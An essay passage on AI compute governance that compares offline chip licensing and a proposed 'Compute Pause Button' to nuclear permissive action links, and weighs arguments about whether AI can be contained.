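AI chips could have a rough equivalent of the permissive action link, the coded lock on nuclear weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes, among other measures, "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it has a valid licence from an authority. Like the coded lock, this could shut out a legitimate user, in this case through a fault or a lost licence. Unlike a warhead, a model can be copied, so someone could avoid the lock by moving the model to older chips that lack it.

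The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did no lasting harm because officers had a few minutes to check another sensor. A government worried about a rival's AI project would usually have much longer, because a training run takes weeks or months. Time will be shortest where one automated system responds to another, as in a cyberattack or, more dangerously, in nuclear warning. In Barrett and colleagues' model of false alarms, giving leaders more time to decide cut the estimated risk by two-thirds. The equivalent for AI would be a pause before any irreversible step, though a faster rival might gain from the delay.

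### Three conclusions people draw

Suleyman's rule that useful technologies spread supports the view that AI cannot be contained. His definition of containment includes the ability to close a technology down, and nobody can do that to a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Experts in 1960 were just as sure that the bomb would spread, but they were wrong because they looked at what countries could build and neglected what they wanted. With AI, both ability and desire favor its spread, so the failure of those forecasts gives little reason to expect that AI can be contained.

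Al Ramiah and colleagues believe governments can contain the most dangerous AI by controlling its inputs. Their "Compute Pause Button" would combine limits built into chips, a register of their owners, and export and production controls to prevent any training run above 10^25 operations. They don't assume that governments are ready to do this. The plan is physically practical for now because so few companies can make the chips. It would become less effective as algorithms improve and would do nothing about models already published. Sastry and colleagues accept that such controls may delay the spread of a capability rather than prevent it.

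Horowitz and Kahn think the nuclear comparison is harmful because it raises expectations that no AI agency could meet and distracts from practical rules for each sector. They are right about AI as a whole. A regulator of medical software has little to learn from uranium accounting, and no inspectorate could monitor every use of such a common technology. Their argument is weaker for the few dozen largest data centres, which are about as easy to find as an old uranium diffusion plant and depend on a handful of suppliers.

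Controlling the inputs to those data centres could probably gain some time. Delay worked well against nuclear weapons because many governments lost interest in the bomb while it was still hard to build. Few are likely to lose interest in AI, so a delay would help only if people used it to repair vulnerable software, prepare for misuse and learn to make the models safer.
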